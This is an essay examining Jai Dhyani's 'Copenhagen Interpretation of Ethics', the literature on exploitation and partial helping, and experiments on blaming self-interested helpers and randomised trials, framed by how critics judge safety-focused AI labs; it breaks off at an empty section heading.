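# The "Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics" and blame for AI labs that engage with safety

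## What Jai Dhyani's post says

The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics is the view that anyone who notices a problem or is involved with it is to blame for it, even if they make it better. The name comes from Jai Dhyani's 2015 blog post *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics*. Dhyani rejects the view but thinks it is popular. His examples concern homelessness, taxi fares, wages and water bills, not AI. Readers have since applied the idea to safety-focused labs, which build advanced AI and present reducing its dangers as part of their purpose. People who worry about AI criticize these labs heavily. Do they blame the labs merely for being involved with the problem, or for making it worse?

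Dhyani complains that people treat partial helpers worse than bystanders. A bystander neither causes a problem nor does anything about it. A partial helper makes the problem somewhat better but could do more, whether or not they gain by it. His complaint doesn't defend contributors, whose involvement also makes the problem worse in some respect, so each of his cases depends on whether he is right to treat the helper as partial rather than as a contributor. How far the complaint applies to an AI lab that engages with safety likewise depends on which of the three the lab is.

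Dhyani takes the name "Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics" from quantum mechanics. In the Copenhagen interpretation, a particle can spin both ways at once until someone observes it, and then it has one definite spin. In Dhyani's moral version, observing a problem changes who is to blame for it.

Dhyani describes the view as three claims. First, observing a problem or interacting with it in any way is enough to bring blame. Second, a person who has interacted with a problem is at least guilty of not having done more, even if they left it no worse or slightly better. Third, someone who interacts with a problem and benefits from it is, in his words, "a complete monster". Everyone in his examples did more than observe, and all but one stood to gain money, publicity or converts. The examples therefore offer hardly any evidence that people are blamed just for knowing about a problem.

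### The five cases

The New York case is the exception, and the closest Dhyani comes to an example of pure observation. In 2010 the city's Department of Homeless Services tested Homebase, a programme of counselling, job training and emergency money for people at risk of losing their homes. A lottery assigned applicants either to the programme or to a control group, whose members got no Homebase help while researchers tracked them. Dhyani argues that this changed nothing for the people refused, because Homebase was already helping as many people as it could and the city had only labelled some of those it was not helping. Scott Stringer, the Manhattan borough president, objected that the city should not be "making guinea pigs out of its most vulnerable", and a councilwoman, Annabel Palma, spoke of "lab rats", according to The Tech's *'Control group' in NYC homeless study denied aid* (2010).

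Reporting from the time supports much of Dhyani's account. Buckley (2010) wrote in *To Test Housing Program, Some Are Denied Aid*, a New York Times article, that Homebase gave full help to 5,500 households a year and turned away another 1,500 because money ran out. Dennis Culhane, a professor of social policy and a consultant on the study, argued that it only changed which households were refused. The ethics board of Abt Associates, the research firm that helped run the study, approved it on similar grounds and added that the control group could seek help elsewhere.

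The applicants were behind on their rent and facing eviction but not yet homeless, although Dhyani describes them as homeless. A family that lost the draw could get no help from Homebase for two years. *Evaluation of the Homebase Community Prevention Program* (Rolston, Geyer and colleagues, 2013), the final report on the trial, explains that applicants who declined to join the study could not use Homebase during the enrolment period either. Over about 27 months, control-group families with children spent an average of 32.2 nights in city shelters, compared with 9.6 for families with access to the programme, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

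None of this proves that the trial made homelessness worse. If Homebase filled as many places as it would have anyway, the lottery only changed which families went without help. Nor did anyone know beforehand that going without it would hurt them. The city had boasted that over 90 per cent of the families it helped stayed out of shelters, but as the commissioner, Seth Diamond, told Buckley, people who seek out such a programme may be resourceful enough to manage without it. The trial settled that doubt. Rolston and colleagues also put the saving on shelter at $2,375 a family, slightly more than the programme's cost of $2,235. A critic could answer that the study cost $577,000, enough to help about 258 more families if the city could have spent the money that way. On the whole, New York still looks like a partial helper. But Angie Almodovar, a pregnant mother of two who lost the draw and had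 to piece together her rent from a charity and a public grant, had a grievance against the city that she didn't have against bystanders.

Dhyani's example from Austin is stronger than he made it. In March 2012 BBH Labs, a unit of an advertising agency, gave mobile WiFi devices to 13 people from a homeless shelter and sent them out among visitors to South by Southwest, the city's technology, film and music festival. Dhyani gives their pay as $20 a day plus donations, and the $20 matches early reports such as CBS News' *Some Texas Homeless Work As 'Hotspots' At SXSW*. Coyle (2012), in *'Homeless Hotspot' stunt stirs debate at SXSW*, reports $20 up front and at least $50 a day for about six hours. BBH Labs said in Street Sense Media's *BBH Labs Responds* that the $20 was only the cash part of a guaranteed $50 a shift, and that the shelter's case managers would help manage the rest. A worker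 gave a Voice Media Group reporter a different account, so the amount is in some dispute.

A writer at Wired compared the scheme to "something out of a darkly satirical science-fiction dystopia". Jon Mitchell of the blog ReadWriteWeb called the workers "helpless pieces of privilege-extending human infrastructure". GOOD's *The Critics of South by Southwest's Homeless Hotspots Haven't Met Jonathan Hill* contrasted his description with the workers' own opinions. The organisers told the workers about the bad press and offered to stop a day early without cutting their pay, but the workers voted unanimously to continue. Dhyani exaggerates when he writes that almost no one was doing anything for Austin's homeless, since the scheme ran through a shelter, Front Steps, whose staff helped homeless people every day.

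GOOD's reporter also noticed people walking around the festival for FedEx in jackets covered with charging ports, and heard few complaints about them. The FedEx volunteers did similar work but did not come from a shelter. This rough comparison favours Dhyani, because the anger had more to do with the workers being homeless than with the job. A critic might reply that a demeaning job is worse for someone who cannot easily turn it down.

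Uber raises its fares when ride requests exceed the available cars. Dhyani defends this because higher fares bring out more drivers, so a person who would have found no car can choose an expensive one. Critics call the practice gouging. The Conversation's *How does Uber's surge pricing work and how ethical is it* recounts that Uber quadrupled its rate during the hostage siege in Sydney in December 2014, and that people spoke of "siege pricing". Uber apologised within days. In *An Apology*, Curran (2014) explained that the increase was automatic and encouraged drivers to go where people needed them.

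The evidence on waiting times supports Dhyani. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, reports an average wait of 2.6 minutes after a sold-out concert in New York. When surge pricing broke down one New Year's Eve, estimated waits rose to 8 minutes and a quarter of requests went unfilled. The study is on Uber's own website, and Uber has an interest in the result. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing* (Castillo, 2025) makes a broader comparison between surge pricing and a single overall price level. It estimates that surge pricing benefits riders by 3.57 per cent of gross revenue. Drivers lose 0.98 per cent, with the largest losses among those who work long hours, and Uber's current profits fall by 0.50 per cent. Surge pricing therefore leaves some people worse off, but not the riders on whose behalf critics complained, and Uber does not seem to profit in the way a charge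 of gouging supposes.

Evan Thornley, a co-founder of the internet company LookSmart, told a start-up conference in Sydney in September 2014 that the labour market undervalued women and that he had hired better people as a result. He said he gave them more responsibility and a larger share of the rewards than they were likely to find elsewhere, and they still often cost less than a less capable man. Dhyani argues that if enough employers sought out underpaid women, their competing offers would close much of the pay gap, even if the employers acted only out of greed. Many women in the audience were "pretty furious", according to Startup Daily's *Well shit, that was a dumb thing to do* (2014).

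Dhyani mentions neither the slide behind Thornley, which read "Women like men, only cheaper", nor Thornley's apology. SmartCompany (2014) reported that Thornley admitted he had "stuffed that up" and said he had always paid men and women the same for the same work. If that is true, he was not the employer Dhyani imagined, who paid slightly less sexist wages than his rivals, and some of the anger was about the joke on the slide rather than his hiring.

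The last case is an offer the animal-rights group PETA made in July 2014, after Detroit had begun cutting off water to households with unpaid bills. Dhyani says PETA offered to pay the bill of any family that went vegan for 30 days and to add a basket of vegan food, which was more than almost anyone else was doing for these families. PETA's press release (2014) describes a smaller offer, limited to ten residents and funded by one member. The city had paused the shutoffs by then.

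Bustle's *Go Vegan, Detroit, and PETA Will Pay Your Overdue Water Bill* said that if PETA really wanted to help, it should probably have given the money without a condition. This is a plain example of blaming a helper for not doing more. Rick Cohen, in Nonprofit Quarterly (2014), was angrier and had a different complaint. He accused PETA of "preying on poor people" and advised Detroiters to take the money and forget the pledge. He thought more kindly of the Detroit Water Project, which had attracted more than 4,000 donors to pay residents' bills and asked for nothing in return, but he still worried that the water department was handing out account details without customers' approval. People do question even helpers who set no conditions, but Cohen was contemptuous only of PETA, which set one.

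### The drowning child

Dhyani explains the view's appeal with a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer. A man walking past a pond sees a child drowning. He should obviously save her, even though it would ruin his clothes. Singer asks why the duty to save a child far away should be any weaker, when a small donation could do it at no greater cost. Dhyani uses a retelling by the comic blogger Philosophy Bro, with a party-goer, a ruined polo shirt and a five-dollar vaccine. Dhyani thinks we feel obligated to the child in the pond because we have noticed her, but not to children thousands of miles away, whom we haven't noticed.

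Singer uses the case to argue that our duties are wider than we assume, while Dhyani uses it to explain why people feel uncomfortable when anyone even mentions distant suffering. People who half believe that noticing a problem puts them at fault would see themselves as guilty once they took in how much suffering there is in the world, and as still guilty unless they gave everything they had, so it is safer for them to look away.

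Most people who read a charity's appeal have noticed the distant child in the ordinary sense but feel no such weight, so "noticing" must mean something more vivid than knowing. Dhyani objects to judging someone who saves one child out of ten more harshly than someone who took another road and never came to the pond. Blaming a man who walks past the pond is not a mistake, and Dhyani does not suggest that it is.

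Dhyani closes with a proposal. He asks what if noticing a problem did not make it worse, and people could improve it a little, even to their own profit, without feeling horrible. Helping a little would then be acceptable, he suggests, the groups in his examples would not be evil, and if everyone took such chances "the world would be a vastly better place". The proposal depends on what philosophers call the non-worseness claim, that a deal that both sides accept and benefit from cannot be morally worse than no deal if refusing to deal is permissible. Several readers attacked the proposal on this point in the comments.

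### Second thoughts

People in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, have discussed the post for years. Several of the movement's members and funders work on AI risk. A reviewer on the movement's online forum thought Dhyani had identified something important about moral debates but was one-sided, and that he would have made a stronger case by asking what could be said for the view he was attacking.

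Dhyani granted the point when he replied a year later. He said he had written the post primarily for himself, because he was afraid that getting involved in things would leave him feeling responsible for them forever, and afraid of doing a little when he could not commit to a lot. His account is evidence that the view can stop someone from helping, but he is only one person, and experimenters have looked for the pattern in larger groups. He added that if he wrote a sequel, it would focus on the alternative, which is that helping a little is fine and sacrifice is only a means to helping, but one should beware of the temptation to overlook harms. The warning about harms was new, since in 2015 he had assumed that the helpers in his examples made nothing worse. A lab cannot assume that about itself if its research may hasten the danger it warns about.

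The original page has since gone offline, as Rathi (2026) notes in *Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics*. The name is still used as a tag for sorting posts on LessWrong, a discussion site with many writers on AI risk. In the tag's summary, *Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics*, jimrandomh mentions only interacting with a problem and leaves out observing it, which fits Dhyani's own cases better than his definition did.

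In *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics vs Quantifying Sacred Values*, the blogger Rosie (2022) argued that Dhyani had conflated two complaints. The first is that the helper could have given more, which is how Rosie explains the reaction to Homebase. The second is that someone has traded in something sacred. Rosie follows Philip Tetlock in defining a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that nobody may weigh it against ordinary goods. On this reading, the Austin scheme offended people because it exchanged dignity for money, and PETA offended them because it seemed to use other people's misfortune to further its own cause. Higher pay or paying more water bills would not have calmed these critics. Rosie thinks both kinds of anger are misplaced when the people concerned have agreed to the deal, but wants a separate name for the anger at sacred trades.

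The critics' words support the distinction, but not entirely the way the cases are sorted. Critics who spoke of guinea pigs and lab rats were objecting about dignity as much as about the amount of help, and those who demanded that PETA drop its condition were asking for more generosity. A single act can draw both complaints, sometimes from the same person.

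## When a partial helper can deserve more blame than a bystander

Dhyani does not set out his argument in steps, but his cases rely on something like this:

1. The bystander does nothing wrong.
2. The helper leaves nobody worse off than the bystander does, and everyone who takes part agrees to the arrangement.
3. If doing nothing is blameless, then doing something that is at least as good for everyone, with their agreement, is no worse.
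4. So the helper cannot be more to blame than the bystander.

Dhyani defends his helpers case by case, but he takes the third step for granted. That step is the non-worseness claim, which Alan Wertheimer named in his 1996 book *Exploitation*. Most philosophers understand exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the claim also requires that no outsider is made worse off. Most writers on exploitation, including Wertheimer himself, doubt the non-worseness claim.

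Matt Zwolinski, who defends the claim, explained its appeal in *Which is Worse*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. A sweatshop offers low wages, long hours and bad conditions, yet its workers presumably take the job because it beats their other options. Most people who condemn the owner do nothing lasting for those workers. The puzzle is why they think the owner is so much worse than they are. Zwolinski points out two possible solutions. Exploitation may be less bad than it seems, or neglect may be worse. Dhyani wants us to think better of the exploiters. His drowning child example suggests that we should instead think worse of neglect, since the man who walks past the pond is hardly innocent. If the bystander does wrong too, a helper may deserve a lot of blame and still deserve less than the bystander.

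### Unfair marriages and broken feet

In Wertheimer's best-known objection, A and B are dating, and A would do nothing wrong by declining to marry B. Instead, A offers to marry B, but only if B accepts an unfair division of money, housework and childcare. B would prefer a fair marriage but is better off with this one than with none. Wertheimer thought it not "preposterous" to say that A acts worse by marrying B on these terms than by not marrying B at all.

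Zwolinski finds the example compelling but distrusts it, because close relationships may have standards that don't apply to trade between strangers. The story also emphasizes the unfair terms without explaining what makes B's life so bad that such a marriage would improve it. He accepts the claim's odd results because it also seems odd to say that helping someone a little is worse than not helping them at all.

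Readers of Dhyani's post proposed harsher cases. One recalled the Protestant missionaries who offered starving Catholics food during the Irish famine if they would convert, and whom people in Ireland still hate. Dhyani sympathised, because as a child he had to profess religious beliefs he did not hold. But he still preferred a world in which people can trade their beliefs for food to one in which they starve. Another reader imagined a man who gives a starving stranger a week's food in return for permission to crush every bone in his feet with a sledgehammer. The stranger agrees and survives. If the non-worseness claim is true, this man is no worse than someone who did nothing to help.

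Hardly anyone will believe that. The same reader suggested that such deals are wrong because the helper demands a price that isn't necessary to provide the help. A trader who carries water into a war zone may have to charge a lot to cover the danger, but a hungry man's broken feet don't make it more expensive to feed him. Critics can use this explanation to distinguish the cases that Dhyani groups together, because Uber's higher fares bring out more drivers, while a vegan pledge doesn't help pay a water bill.

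### Saving one child instead of two

A helper can also act wrongly without asking for anything in return. In *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017), the philosopher Joe Horton imagines a building about to collapse on two children. You can save one of them by holding open a small gap, or both by holding open a larger one. Either way, you will lose both arms.

Horton reasons that you may walk away, because nobody has to give up their arms for strangers. But if you do give them up, it would be wrong to save only one child, since saving the other requires no further sacrifice. If you dislike one of the children and are not going to save both, you can either walk away, which is permissible, or save one, which is wrong. We ought to choose a permissible option over a wrong one, so it seems to follow that you ought to let both children die. That is absurd, so at least one of the steps must be false.

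Horton's solution is to deny that everyone may walk away. People who would not give up their arms for either child may do so. But people who are willing to lose their arms for one child cannot use that loss as an excuse, so they ought to save both. If they won't, they ought to do the next best thing and save one.

This avoids the absurd result, but it comes close to the view Dhyani was attacking, because a person's willingness to help now puts them under a duty that the unwilling escape. Pummer (2019) makes a similar objection in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*. Suppose two people both keep their arms. One was willing to lose them but loved them too much to go through with it, and the other was never willing. On Horton's account, only the willing one did wrong. Pummer objects that morality presumably doesn't require less of scrooges.

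Pummer would give up the rule that one should always choose a permissible act over a wrong one. He imagines two buttons, each of which will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals. The first saves a hundred children. The second saves the same hundred and also saves another child from losing a foot. You may refuse to press either button, and it would be wrong to press the first, because a child would needlessly lose a foot. But we shouldn't conclude that someone who won't press the second must leave a hundred children to die. Pummer says that such a person has a "conditional permission" to press the first, meaning that they may press it given that they are not going to press the second. *Something Is Okay!*, a paper in Philosophy & Public Affairs, takes a position closer to Dhyani's and argues that giving only partial help is simply permissible.

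If Pummer is right, a partial helper can do wrong when a bystander does not, even if it is better that they helped. In *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Daniel Muñoz suggests that we might blame the person who saves only one child for showing that they are, at best, indifferent to the other. A bystander may care about both children but be unable to face losing their arms. Still, most of us would feel more admiration than anger towards someone who gave up both arms for a stranger's child.

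The example supports only a small part of what Dhyani's critics say. They blame helpers for not doing more, but in most of his cases doing more would have required a greater sacrifice from the helper. BBH Labs would have had to spend more to pay its workers better, and Horton's argument doesn't show that it was obliged to. The argument applies better to a donor who gives $1,000 to a wasteful charity when an equally easy gift would do ten times as much good. Horton and Pummer both think that a wasteful gift like this can be wrong even when giving nothing is permissible.

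### Duties that come with involvement

People who get involved sometimes owe more than bystanders do, and one reason is that others rely on them. The common law, the judge-made law of England and many of its former colonies, generally lets a stranger watch someone drown. A Canadian appeal judge, Arthur Jessup, complained in 1970 that a person could sit on the beach and smoke while it happened. But if a strong swimmer runs into the sea, two other people who were about to go in may sit down again. If the swimmer then gets bored halfway and turns back, the drowning man is worse off than if the swimmer had stayed on the sand. American criminal law recognises an extreme version of this duty. A court can convict someone who takes a helpless person into their care, shuts that person away from anyone who might help, and then neglects them.

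This duty has limits. If nobody else was on the beach and the swimmer leaves the man no worse off, reliance gives us no reason to blame the swimmer more than someone who never went in. The swimmer may also hand the rescue over to someone able to finish it. Reliance alone therefore does not support Dhyani's fear of endless responsibility.

Elias Kunnas has extended Dhyani's idea from moral blame to liability law. The rescue rule partly supports him, since someone who never enters the water can't be sued for a botched rescue. But liability under the rule depends on whether the rescuer made things worse or kept other help away, not merely on whether they noticed the problem or got involved. Lawmakers in many places have also passed Good Samaritan laws, which protect people who give reasonable help, because they feared that the threat of a lawsuit would deter rescuers. Some countries go further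 and require strangers to attempt a rescue, so a bystander who does nothing breaks the law. Kunnas's extension therefore works better as a warning about incentives than as a description of the principle behind the law.

Promises create duties more directly. Suppose a business promises to pay a shelter's heating bill all winter, and the shelter turns down another donor. If the business stops paying in January, it has wronged the shelter in a way that neighboring shops have not, even though it paid for two months and they paid nothing. Critics who accuse AI labs of breaking safety pledges make this kind of complaint. But a promise commits people only to what they promised. The business doesn't owe the shelter a new roof, and it owes nothing further if the shelter releases it from the pledge.

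Knowledge and power raise a different difficulty, because bystanders can have them too. A surveyor who smells gas while valuing a house ought to warn the family, who haven't noticed it. Here observing a problem does create a duty, as Dhyani's opponents might say. But a passer-by who smelled the gas would have the same duty, and either of them could meet it with a phone call, without having to repair the boiler.

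Horton develops the point about power in a later paper on exploitation, which Muñoz discusses. Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his sight. You will give it to him only if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day, or about 63 cents an hour. His work is worth far more than $1,000 to you, so you could give him shorter hours and better conditions and still break even. Horton's principle is that if you can spare someone a serious harm at no cost to yourself or anyone else, and without breaking any other moral rule, it is wrong not to. You would therefore act wrongly whether you exploited Bob or ignored him.

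Muñoz doubts that this explains every case, because an exploiter may have no way to break even. In Hong Kong, many foreign women do domestic work for 15 hours a day, six days a week, and have to leave the country if they quit and can't find a new employer within two weeks. It is far from clear that the government could find fairer terms that would cost Hong Kong nothing, but the arrangement still looks exploitative. Muñoz answers that a right to refuse a deal does not include a right to exploit. He admits that this doesn't explain why exploitation is wrong when both sides agree and benefit. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that in many standard cases it isn't wrong, because the people involved have validly consented.

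Finally, a helper may come to have a stake in the problem continuing. A reader of Dhyani's post worried that if firms could profit from the cheap labour of homeless people, they might one day lobby to keep people homeless. Dhyani replied that the same worry would apply to any voluntary exchange, and that doctors profit from illness but nobody condemns them for it. Another reader brought up private prisons, which people accuse of lobbying for laws that would fill their cells. Dhyani conceded that in this case the incentives and the influence might combine to encourage hurting people.

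He still had doubts about the economics. He calculated that a worker on $10 an hour costs about $20,000 a year, while keeping someone in prison costs about $50,000, so a prison funded by its inmates' labour would still need at least $30,000 per inmate from the state each year. He didn't see why the state would pay that to lock up people it didn't need to. A reader replied that he was wrong to treat the state as a single customer, because a politician can win votes by being tough on crime while taxpayers cover the bill.

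The reply seems right, and it helps explain why doctors are different. Patients can usually go to another doctor, and one doctor has little power to make a whole town ill. A prison company holds people who cannot switch to a competitor, and it may be able to influence the law. Outsiders have reason to watch a helper closely if it has a stake in the problem, especially if it also has some power over whether the problem continues. But a stake does not prove guilt, and a prison company that never lobbied for longer sentences would not deserve blame for having a motive to do so.

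### Four people and a broken water main

A made-up example shows how far Dhyani's argument reaches. A town's water main has burst, and a bottle of clean water is worth $5 to anyone who lives there. It costs $1 to bring a bottle in. Four people hear the news:

- The bystander stays at home.
- The partial helper gives away 100 bottles, though she could afford to give more.
- The helper who profits sells 100 bottles at $4 each.
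- The contributor also sells 100 bottles at $4 each, but his lorry cracks a drain in a side street, and the people who live there, who bought no water from him, have to pay $60 to repair it.

The baseline is the situation we compare each act with. The table uses three: no water comes, someone sells 100 bottles at a fair price (say $2), or a charity gives away 100 bottles. In the last case, suppose the charity's lorry will come if nobody else does but will turn back if the driver hears that the town has a supply.

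| | Effect on the agent | Effect on residents, compared with no water | Compared with a fair sale | Compared with the charity's free water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | $0 | $0 | −$300 | $0 |
| Partial helper | −$100 | +$500 | +$200 | $0 |
| Helper who profits | +$300 | +$100 | −$200 | −$400 |
| Contributor | +$300 | +$40 | −$260 | −$460 |

If no water would otherwise have come, Dhyani's argument protects both the woman who gives water away and the man who sells it without damaging anything. Each leaves some residents better off and none worse off. The man's $300 profit doesn't matter, because it takes nothing from the buyers that they would have had without him.

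The contributor also does the town some good overall, since his customers gain $100 and his neighbours lose $60. But the people in the side street never agreed to the damage and got nothing in return, so the non-worseness claim doesn't cover him. He would have to argue instead that it is acceptable to harm some people to help others more, which is much harder to defend when he keeps $300 for himself. He could also pay for the drain, which would still leave him $240 and give him the same defence as the other seller.

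Both sellers look worse when compared with a fair sale, because their customers could have had the same water for half the price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is better off than if she had met nobody but worse off than if the seller had treated her fairly. The entry suggests that the choice of baseline hardly affects our final judgement, because on either description she should have had a better deal. That may be true if we are judging only the seller, but the baseline matters when we compare the seller with a bystander, because the bystander does worst by the fair-sale standard.

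Critics who hold sellers to a fair price but excuse everyone who stayed at home need to explain the difference. *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (2022) defends one explanation, that employers can owe their workers a fair wage even though they never had to hire them. Similarly, nobody has to have children, but parents owe their children far more than strangers do. It is less obvious that selling someone a bottle of water creates such a duty.

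The charity's lorry changes the result again. Now the partial helper makes no difference, both sellers leave the residents much worse off, and the bystander does no harm because the free water arrives. A reader of Dhyani's post described a similar danger, using the example of a very lazy man who breaks his leg. The pain has almost driven him to see a doctor when someone starts selling him morphine for ten dollars. Each dose makes him feel better, but he never gets his leg set. The reader thought partial help might sometimes relieve the pressure for a proper solution in the same way. A critic who used this argument against a particular helper would need evidence that a proper solution would otherwise have come.

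A contributor can use the same reasoning to defend himself. Suppose that if he had stayed at home, another trader would have come, sold water at the same price and cracked the same drain. Compared with that, he has harmed nobody. But the people in the side street would still be right to send him the bill, because he broke their drain.

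## Whether people blame helpers more, and whether it stops them helping

Dhyani assumed that the helpers in his examples made nothing worse. In *Asymmetric Justice* (2019), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz extended Dhyani's complaint to useful projects that also do some harm, as many do. He calls Dhyani's post required reading and believes that most people act as if the Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics were true, although they don't consciously believe it.

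In the essay, Zvi recounts a conversation in which someone defined justice as giving appropriate punishment to people who have done bad things. He asked whether it would also be unjust if someone saved a life and nobody rewarded them. He then describes three ways of keeping score. An asymmetric system counts only bad acts, while a symmetric one adds points for good acts and subtracts them for bad ones. The third, from *The Good Place*, a television comedy about the afterlife, always counts bad effects but counts good effects only if the person was trying to do good.

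Suppose a retired nurse opens a free clinic on Saturdays. She vaccinates children, which we can count as 60 points of good, and finds dangerous blood pressure in time to treat it, which adds 30. She also unintentionally brings customers to a struggling café next door, which adds 10. But a few patients catch flu in her crowded waiting room, which subtracts 5. The table gives her score if she wants to help people, if she only wants votes in a council election, and if she never opens the clinic.

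| | Wants to help | Wants votes | Stays at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | +95 | +95 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| *The Good Place* | +85 | −5 | 0 |

Under the asymmetric system, the nurse should stay at home. If she opened a second, identical clinic, she would be blamed for twice as much harm, even though she would also help twice as many people. Zvi argues that anyone who does enough things will eventually do some harm, however good their motives, so such a system effectively discourages action. In the television show, a shopper loses twelve points for buying a tomato because a bad man owns the company that grew it, and nobody has got into the Good Place for centuries.

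One good reply to Zvi is that good works don't cancel out bad ones. If they did, a surgeon who had saved a hundred patients could carelessly kill the next one and deserve no blame. The patients who caught flu have a complaint against the nurse, and the vaccinated children can't forgive her on their behalf. People can also reward good work separately, such as with pay and gratitude, so they may still value the benefits even if they don't subtract them when punishing harm. These points are a reason to blame the nurse if she could easily have opened a window, but not to tell her she should never have opened the clinic, or to blame a partial helper who harmed nobody.

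Zvi's claim about what most people believe is his own impression. Psychologists can test whether people blame helpers more by asking them to judge imaginary helpers, but they have to look at what people do to learn whether the blame puts anyone off helping.

### Helpers with something to gain

*Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) reports four experiments on people and companies that benefit from doing good. In the first, 162 adults read about a man who wanted to win a woman's affection, so he spent several hours a week volunteering where she worked. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter and others that she worked at a coffee shop, but in both versions he did a good job. Participants rated his morality on a nine-point scale, giving him 4.75 at the shelter and 5.62 at the coffee shop.

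Participants rated the man lower when he chose the place where he helped homeless people, although he was only after the woman in both stories. Because of that motive, the scoring in *The Good Place* would give him zero both times. Still, participants hardly saw him as the "complete monster" of Dhyani's description, since his rating of 4.75 is only just below the middle of the scale.

Another group read both stories. They rated the man about equally moral in each, and thought his work at the shelter did clearly more good than what he did in the other story (6.46 to 4.90). This fits Zvi's suspicion that people don't consciously hold the view. Readers who could compare the helper with someone who did nothing for the homeless didn't treat him as worse, but critics of a real helper seldom have that comparison.

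Newman and Cain think that a selfish good deed makes people imagine an unselfish one. People wonder why the man at the shelter didn't volunteer out of kindness, but not why the man at the coffee shop wasn't at a shelter. They tested this on 145 adults with a story about a business owner called Mulberry, who wanted more customers. In one version he gave millions to charity to attract them, and in the other he spent the millions on advertising.

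Mulberry scored 5.70 as a donor and 6.34 as an advertiser, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .052, just above .05). Newman and Cain reminded other participants of what else Mulberry could have done. They told those who read about the donation that he could have bought advertising instead, which would also have improved his company's reputation but given nothing to charity. They told those who read about the advertising that he could have given all the money away. These participants gave the donor 6.53 and the advertiser 5.49.

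Without the reminder, people seem to have compared the donor with a more generous man and the advertiser with other advertisers. The reminder led them to compare the donor with someone who did no good at all, and they thought better of him. This is useful to Dhyani because it suggests that much of the extra blame comes from a comparison people haven't thought about and will drop when someone points out a different one.

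The last experiment is less helpful to him. It used a real campaign by the clothing company Gap, which had pledged half its profits from certain products to fight diseases such as AIDS and malaria. The 206 participants were divided into four groups, and their average ratings of the company's morality were:

| What participants read | Morality, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the campaign | 5.86 |
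| Gap gives half the profits away | 7.12 |
| Gap gives half away and keeps half | 5.93 |
| The same, with a reminder that Gap didn't have to give anything | 6.91 |

When people noticed that Gap was making money, it lost nearly all the moral credit it had gained by giving. They didn't rate it as less moral than people who knew of no donation did, but they liked and trusted it less and were less keen to buy its products, with a combined score of 5.16 compared with 5.74. However, Newman and Cain tested that lower score against the other three groups together, not against the uninformed group alone.

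Getting no credit for helping is better than getting extra blame, and Dhyani's complaint is about extra blame. Newman and Cain also cite earlier research in which people gave less credit to donors with a personal connection to the cause, which is another case of lost credit. The evidence that people rate a self-interested helper below someone who does no good comes from small groups, with about 50 people reading each story about the volunteer and about 36 in each Mulberry group. The statistical evidence is much stronger for the reversal after the reminder than for the original gap. It would be worth repeating the experiments with more people before relying on the size of the effect.

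The experiments mainly test Dhyani's claim that people condemn those who benefit from helping. They also bear on his claim that people blame helpers for not doing more, because participants who thought Mulberry had not been as altruistic as he could have been tended to rate him lower. But every helper in these stories had something to gain, so the experiments did not test how people judge someone who gives a little, gets nothing for it and could have given more.

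### Objections to experiments

The claim that people will blame someone merely for observing a problem is harder to test. The closest evidence concerns randomised trials, in which someone introduces a policy and also watches what happens, as New York did with Homebase. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Some read that an organisation would introduce policy A for everyone, some read the same about policy B, and some read that it would assign people to A or B at random and compare the results. People often approved of either policy on its own but objected to the test. In one scenario, teachers would receive bonuses or extra holiday, and in another, posters or badges would remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections.

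Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, had reached the opposite conclusion in their own research and thought Meyer's team had made the wrong comparison. For example, if 30 per cent of the guests at a dinner can't have dairy and a different 30 per cent can't have peanuts, a dessert containing one of these is bad for 30 per cent of them. A lottery between the two desserts is a problem for 60 per cent, even though none of them objects to lotteries. In the same way, a few people may dislike bonuses for teachers, a few others may dislike extra holiday, and all of them may object to a trial that includes both.

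Dietvorst and colleagues argued that the trial should be compared with whichever policy each person likes least. Meyer's participants had rated only one policy each, so Dietvorst's team had to estimate that comparison. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies and used the correlation between the two ratings to pair up the original participants. Across the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the average rating was 3.48 for the trial and 3.44 for the less-liked policy, so the dislike of experiments disappeared. Meyer's team denied that their critics had corrected a mistake, and said the critics had combined new data with some of the old and reached a different conclusion.

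A better way to settle the argument is to have the same people judge both policies and the trial. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) did this in five preregistered studies with 1,955 participants, reported in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*. Many participants disapproved of the trial even though they approved of both policies, which is a good answer to the dessert example.

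It doesn't answer another objection, which is about the stories themselves. Someone who reads only about the posters doesn't learn about the badges, while someone who reads about the trial learns that the hospital director knows two ways to prevent deadly infections and is withholding one of them from each group of doctors, for no stated reason. Dietvorst and colleagues think it is reasonable to object to that. They make a similar point about a scenario in which a Doctor Jones gives half his patients one blood-pressure drug and half another. Jones seems unsure how to treat his patients only in the trial, where he may also be breaking the law by experimenting without oversight. In their view, the real-life scandals over experiments by Facebook and the dating site OkCupid were also about what the companies did to people, such as lying to users about how well they matched a potential date.

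If this is right, participants blamed the hospital director not for observing but for failing to do more once the trial had made them aware that he could. Mulberry's donation may have bothered people for much the same reason. Also, no one in these scenarios simply stands by, since the director who puts up posters for everyone is as involved with the problem as the one who runs the trial. Meyer's research tests whether people object more when someone learns from an intervention as well as making it, which leaves open whether they would blame someone who only watched.

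### Harm by doing nothing

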